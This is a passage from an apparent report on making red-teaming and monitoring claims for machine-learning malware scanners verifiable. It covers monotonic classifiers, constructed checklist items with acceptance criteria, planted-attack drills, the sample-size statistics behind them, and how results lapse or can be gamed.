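Any limit on the number of bytes changed is still artificial for malware, so Gimenez and colleagues specify which kinds of change the attacker can make and allow any number of them. They build on the monotonic classifiers described earlier, whose malware score never falls when a feature's value rises. If none of the allowed changes can lower a feature's value, a malicious program that the classifier blocks will stay blocked however many changes the attacker makes.

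The proof requires features that the attacker cannot reduce. A count of a program's sections qualifies if the attacker can add sections but not remove them. The proportion of a particular byte does not, because adding other bytes lowers it. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that they considered hard to reduce, including the numbers of sections and imported functions.

Making the classifiers monotonic greatly reduced their accuracy on ordinary files. With these features, the area under the ROC curve fell from 92.3% for a standard set of decision trees to 76.2% for a monotonic one, and from 89.9% to 69.0% for neural networks.

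None of the eight attacks got any of the 200 test files past either monotonic classifier or the ordinary neural network. On the attack results alone, the network looks just as robust as the monotonic classifiers and far more accurate. But the attacks might have missed a weakness in the network, while the proof rules one out in the monotonic classifiers. A buyer would have to decide whether that assurance justifies losing about 20 points of performance. An ordinary random forest, another method based on decision trees, had an area of 94.6% and let only 1.5% of the files through, but it also lacks a proof.

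Without suitable features, a monotonic classifier can be less robust than an ordinary one. On a standard set of several thousand features, many of which attackers can lower, the monotonic network stopped all the attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. Details of the model can also invalidate the proof. Gibert and colleagues note that an earlier defence, a version of MalConv restricted to non-negative weights, fails if its last layer is a softmax. A softmax compares separate scores for "benign" and "malicious", so added content can raise the benign score.

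The 40 features were chosen on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. This is true of some criminals, who rent malware that others have written. But the original author can remove an imported function or merge two sections, and the proof doesn't apply to an attacker who can do that.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one that uses suitably transformed features. Monotonicity therefore doesn't have to cause low accuracy, and better features might raise it. The proof doesn't show how to find these features in practice, so they built ERDALT to try to learn them from 1,033 examples of attacks. It reached an area under the curve of 93.0% and stopped every attack on 96% of files. They claim only that it was robust in tests, because a guarantee would require examples of every kind of change an attacker could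 make.

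## What a verifiable checklist item would contain

A company can truthfully answer yes to ALTAI's question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" after testing almost anything. To check the answer, an outsider needs to know what the company claims, what would have counted as failure and where the evidence is.

A checklist item can hold, in a few lines, the same information that engineers in safety-critical industries put in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), they break the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, adds that the result should state which changes would require a new assessment.

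### The red-teaming question rewritten

The table rewrites ALTAI's question for the cloud service in the earlier examples. It is an illustration, not taken from any published standard, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the malicious programs that scanner version 8.2 normally blocks at a threshold of 0.50, an attacker can get fewer than 10% past it |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the model, the threshold and any detector, and has one hour of computing time per program |
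| Inputs covered | Windows programs of up to 10 megabytes with added content or altered headers, up to twice their original size, but not programs rebuilt from source code |
| Test | Outside testers attack 300 programs from different malware families, drawn at random from those the scanner blocked in the past 90 days, and confirm in a sandbox that the altered versions still work |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 20 working programs get through, and the scanner blocks at most 80 of 100,000 recent harmless files |
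| Evidence kept | Original and altered programs, scores, sandbox records, attack code, software versions and the results of every earlier attempt |
| Person responsible | The head of detection, who can stop a release |
| Result lapses | After 12 months, or when the model, threshold or training data change, unless a retest confirms the result |

The criterion allows 20 successes, or 6.7%, to leave room for chance. If the true rate were 10%, the testers would see 20 or fewer successes only about 3% of the time. The limit on harmless files stops the company from passing with a scanner that blocks nearly everything.

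A 10% limit would be hard to meet. In Gibert and colleagues' strongest test, their chunk-based classifier let about 15% of altered malware through. A company could set a weaker limit, and a verified claim of "fewer than 30%" would still be more useful to a customer than a "yes" on a checklist.

The item does not require any particular defence. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the Fraunhofer catalogue mentioned earlier, similarly separates the criteria for achieving an objective from the measures a developer takes to meet them. The distinction matters because defences go out of date. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still recommends feature squeezing in its guide to the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, although researchers had defeated it by 2017.

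The main claim also depends on smaller ones, for instance that the 300 programs resemble the malware customers receive. Assurance specialists use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that a company record why it accepted or dismissed each defeater, and what assumptions it made. For example, one defeater might be that nobody tested programs rebuilt from source code. The cloud service might dismiss it because the claim excludes those programs. If such programs became common, a reviewer could see from the record that the exclusion had become a serious gap.

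Some published schemes go well beyond ALTAI's question. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, requires tests such as AI red-teaming at least once a year, and before an organisation deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure. An assessor examines a sample of the reports and checks that the organisation acted on them. But the requirement sets no limit on successful attacks, and its examples of threats are poisoning and model inversion, while evasion appears in a separate requirement to identify threats. HITRUST also allows some deficiencies, so a certificate alone doesn't show that an organisation fully met the red-teaming requirement.

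### An item for monitoring

HITRUST requires organisations to check a model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack at least monthly. This is attack-specific monitoring, but a month is long compared with the earlier example, in which four accounts lowered a file's score from 0.91 to 0.46 in an afternoon. The requirement also sets no detection rate or limit on false alarms.

The next table, also a constructed illustration, adds these details for the cloud service.

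| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Monitoring detects at least 95% of searches for an evading file on the live service |
| Attacks that should raise an alert | Submission of at least 30 variants of one malicious program within a week, through up to ten accounts |
| Attacks not covered | Files that an attacker prepares on a private copy or substitute model and submits once |
| Time limit | An alert within one hour of the thirtieth variant, and an analyst's review within four hours |
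| False-positive rate | Fewer than 4.5 false alerts per million ordinary files |
| What happens next | The service blocks close matches for other customers but keeps answering the suspicious accounts, and the analyst decides within a day whether to close them and whom to warn |
| Acceptance criterion | The system misses or is late for at most 8 of 300 planted searches, and raises at most 33 false alerts on 10 million ordinary files |
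| Evidence kept | The test plan, planted files, logs, alert times and analysts' decisions |
| Person responsible | The head of security operations |
| Result lapses | After six months, or when the classifier, detector, logging or alert rules change, unless a retest confirms the result |

The list of attacks not covered matters because without it a customer could assume that a month without alerts means nobody is attacking. The false-positive rate comes from the earlier calculation of how rare false alarms must be for half the alerts to be real. AESIA also recommends a simple form of stateful detection that responds in stages, first recording, then notifying and finally blocking.

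### Planting attacks

An assessor can test the monitoring item with planted attacks, which testers launch on purpose so that everyone can later compare the alerts with a known list. Most of the test can take place in an isolated copy of the service:

1. The assessor writes down the attacks, their timing and the acceptance criterion, and gives a sealed copy to someone outside the monitoring team.
2. Testers replay recorded traffic through the copy and mix in 300 searches, which vary in the program, the method of alteration, the pace and the number of accounts.
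3. The assessor counts the searches that raised an alert within an hour.
4. Analysts investigate the remaining alerts to find out which were false.

The copy has to match the live service. AESIA warns that hardware, software libraries and configuration can differ between test and production environments. It suggests defining both with the same container descriptions, which specify the software a system runs. The copy must also include the live service's store of earlier queries, because a test with a nearly empty store would understate the false-positive rate.

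To find out whether anyone would respond to an alert at three in the morning, testers have to plant a few attacks in the live service without telling the analysts, because a test in a copy of the service can't show this. They should use accounts with no customers behind them, so that no malicious program reaches a real computer. The service must also keep the planted files out of its training data, or the drill could poison the classifier. One manager should know the schedule and be able to stop the response before it harms anyone, for instance if an analyst is about to close an honest customer's account.

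Live drills are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. If a team ran one drill a month for a year and handled all 12 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Drills are better for finding broken procedures, such as an alert that goes to someone who has left the company.

### What the sample sizes can support

If a detector misses a share $m$ of attacks, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent ones is $(1 - m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

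$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses in 300 planted attacks, the miss rate is below about 1%. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of attacks and misses.

| Planted attacks | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the testers planted. If all 300 were quick searches from one account, the result would be weak evidence about slow searches from ten accounts. Testers should also report each kind of attack separately. With 50 attacks of each of six kinds and no misses, the limit for any one kind is 5.8%.

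The attacks must also be independent. Suppose testers apply ten alteration methods to 30 programs each, and the detector catches either all or none of the attacks made with each method. The 300 attacks then provide only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the general point that anyone whose argument relies on an outside theory must show that the theory fits the case. Here, the assessor must show that the planted attacks differ enough for the formula to apply.

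Passing even many independent attacks can be weak evidence of safety if safe and unsafe models fail them at similar rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests in which red teams try to get harmful outputs from AI models. If an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single pass divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the safe model instead fails 85% of the time, five independent passes provide less evidence than that single pass.

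Likewise, catching planted attacks is weak evidence that a detector is good if a poor one would also catch nearly all of them. An assessor can check this by running the attacks against an older or deliberately weakened version of the detector. If that version catches just as many, the attacks need to be harder.

A vendor who claims to have halved its miss rate may need a larger sample than one who claims only that the rate is below a limit. By Kaur's calculations, 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but it takes 458 to shift the odds tenfold in favor of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate.

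Verifying a low false-positive rate requires far more inputs. By the same formula, supporting a claim that the rate is below 4.5 in a million takes about 670,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, as noted earlier. If the detector raises one false alarm, the number rises to about 1.05 million. The monitoring item uses 10 million files. On that many files, a detector with a true rate of 4.5 in a million would raise 45 false alerts on average, and 33 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

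The assessor should draw distinct files from several weeks of traffic. The cloud service receives 670,000 files in under two hours, but that period may not include a major software release, and thousands of copies of the same installer are not independent inputs. Analysts have to investigate every alert, because an apparent false alarm could be a real attack. They don't have to check the millions of files that raised no alert, because any attacks among them would be too few to affect the false-positive rate noticeably.

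### When a result lapses

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system, which AI agents are not. A scanner retrained every night has the same problem. HITRUST's certificates last one or two years, long enough for such a scanner to go through hundreds of versions.

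A small automated test can run every night, though a full one would be impractical. AESIA describes a hypothetical provider whose system decides applications for public aid. One team develops the model, and a second maintains automated attacks that run after every change. The second team has to add new attacks as researchers and criminals discover them.

These tests have to rerun the attacks instead of replaying old adversarial files. The old files exploited weaknesses in the previous model, so a new version may block them all and still be just as easy to fool. Changing the threshold causes a similar problem. If the attack stops once a file scores 0.49, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 blocks that file, but an attacker would continue until the score fell below 0.45.

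Automated checks can cover routine retraining as long as the results stay within agreed limits. Outside testers should repeat the full test after a larger change, such as a new set of features, a new file type or a major shift in the source of the training data. They should also repeat it when a published attack fits the claim but was never tried, or when a real attack gets through. For the monitoring item, a change in logging can matter as much as a new model. If the service stops recording account names, for example, the detector can no longer link ten accounts.

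All of this depends on everyone being able to tell which version a result refers to. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) advises developers to start numbering versions of their code, models and datasets as early as possible. HITRUST requires monthly checks for suspicious changes to data, models, code and settings. These checks could reveal that the version in use differs from the one the testers approved.

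A test result also becomes less relevant over time if the scanner stays the same, because attackers keep finding new methods. The scanner stops changing once its security updates end. In a question about attacks, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether an organisation tells users how long it will provide these updates.

### Dividing the evidence between provider and deployer

The cloud service builds and runs its own scanner, so it can supply all the evidence for both items. When a company installs another firm's scanner, the vendor can show that it resists attacks, but only the company can show that someone responds to alerts.

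HITRUST has a formal way to divide such work, which lets a company "inherit" a supplier's validated results for a requirement instead of proving them again. Of HITRUST's 44 AI requirements, 25 are at least partly inheritable, including logging inputs and outputs. Red-teaming is not, so supplier and customer each have to do their own. The certificate covers only deployed systems, so a vendor could seek one for a scanner it runs in its own cloud, but probably not for a program it only ships to customers.

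Contracts can cover some of what a certificate leaves out. When an AI provider hires an outside developer, AESIA recommends contract terms that require regular security audits, give the provider access to the results and set deadlines for fixing critical weaknesses. A company that buys a scanner could ask for the same terms. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, auditors should also examine how a customer checks its suppliers. For the rewritten items, the vendor should at least disclose the version it tested, the attacker it assumed and the result.

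### Independence and secrecy

An outside assessor is valuable because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, a designer's failure to break a defence is a poor guide to whether others can. The assessor also needs skill, since someone who has never altered a malicious program may report that no attack succeeded when the attacks were simply poor. HITRUST's guidelines recommend assessment teams with experience of AI security. Because such experience is still rare, they suggest that a team without it could file a letter explaining how it made up for the gap, for example through training.

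A company's own red team can run the attacks if an outside assessor chooses the programs, watches part of the test and repeats a random sample of the results. The assessor should also be able to publish a failure, or at least refuse to sign a pass, without losing the fee.

A company can publish the claim, the attacker assumed, the sample size, the result and the date, and show the files, attack code and alert rules only to the assessor. This gives customers some evidence for a "yes" answer without giving attackers files and code that they could use to get past the scanner. Before the test, the company can also publish a hash of the full plan. Anyone who later sees the plan can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the acceptance criterion after seeing the results.

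### Passing the test without stopping attackers

Once passing the test affects sales, a company has a reason to improve its score by any means. It could train the detector on last year's planted attacks, or learn that testers always use newly opened accounts. One of Kaur's conditions for a valid evaluation is that a good result must reflect a real property of the system, not just practice at the test.

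New attacks are the best protection against a detector that has been fitted to the test. An assessor can reuse half of last year's attacks and write new ones to replace the other half. If the detector misses 1% of the old attacks and 15% of the new ones, it has mostly been fitted to the old ones, and 15% is the better estimate of how often it would miss attackers who try something unfamiliar.

A company could also repeat the test until it passes. A scanner that lets exactly 10% of altered programs through has a 3% chance of passing the red-teaming item by luck. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 25%. The item therefore requires a record of every attempt, which the assessor can compare with invoices and computing logs.

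### What it costs a small organisation

The red-teaming item would take 300 hours of computing time, plus perhaps several weeks of work by skilled testers. A large vendor can spread the expense of this work over thousands of customers, but a small company that built its own phishing filter cannot. HITRUST's AI requirements must also accompany a broader security assessment. For a predictive model such as a scanner, the smallest combination of the two has 80 requirements, most of which have nothing to do with evasion.

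A small organisation can often use weaker criteria because it has less traffic. At 5,000 files a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about five false alerts a day, which one person can investigate. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the organisation needs to test about 3,000 clean files without a false alert, which is less than a day's traffic. Testing for a rate of 4.5 in a million would take more than four months and bring little benefit.

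The test for missed attacks does not shrink in the same way, because 300 planted attacks provide the same evidence at a company of any size. A small company could test with 60 and accept an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate, or use a set of attacks that its vendor or an industry group maintains. A shared set is cheaper but easier for detectors to learn and for attackers to obtain.

Documentation can be simple. In another AESIA example, a small provider uses office software to record who has access to each part of the system, and shares the table on its internal wiki. AESIA also advises organisations that use AI systems to arrange a replacement for anyone who is solely in charge of a function. In a company with one security analyst, nobody can meet the monitoring item's four-hour limit for reviewing alerts while that person is on holiday. The company can pay an outside service to cover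 those hours or write a longer limit into the item.
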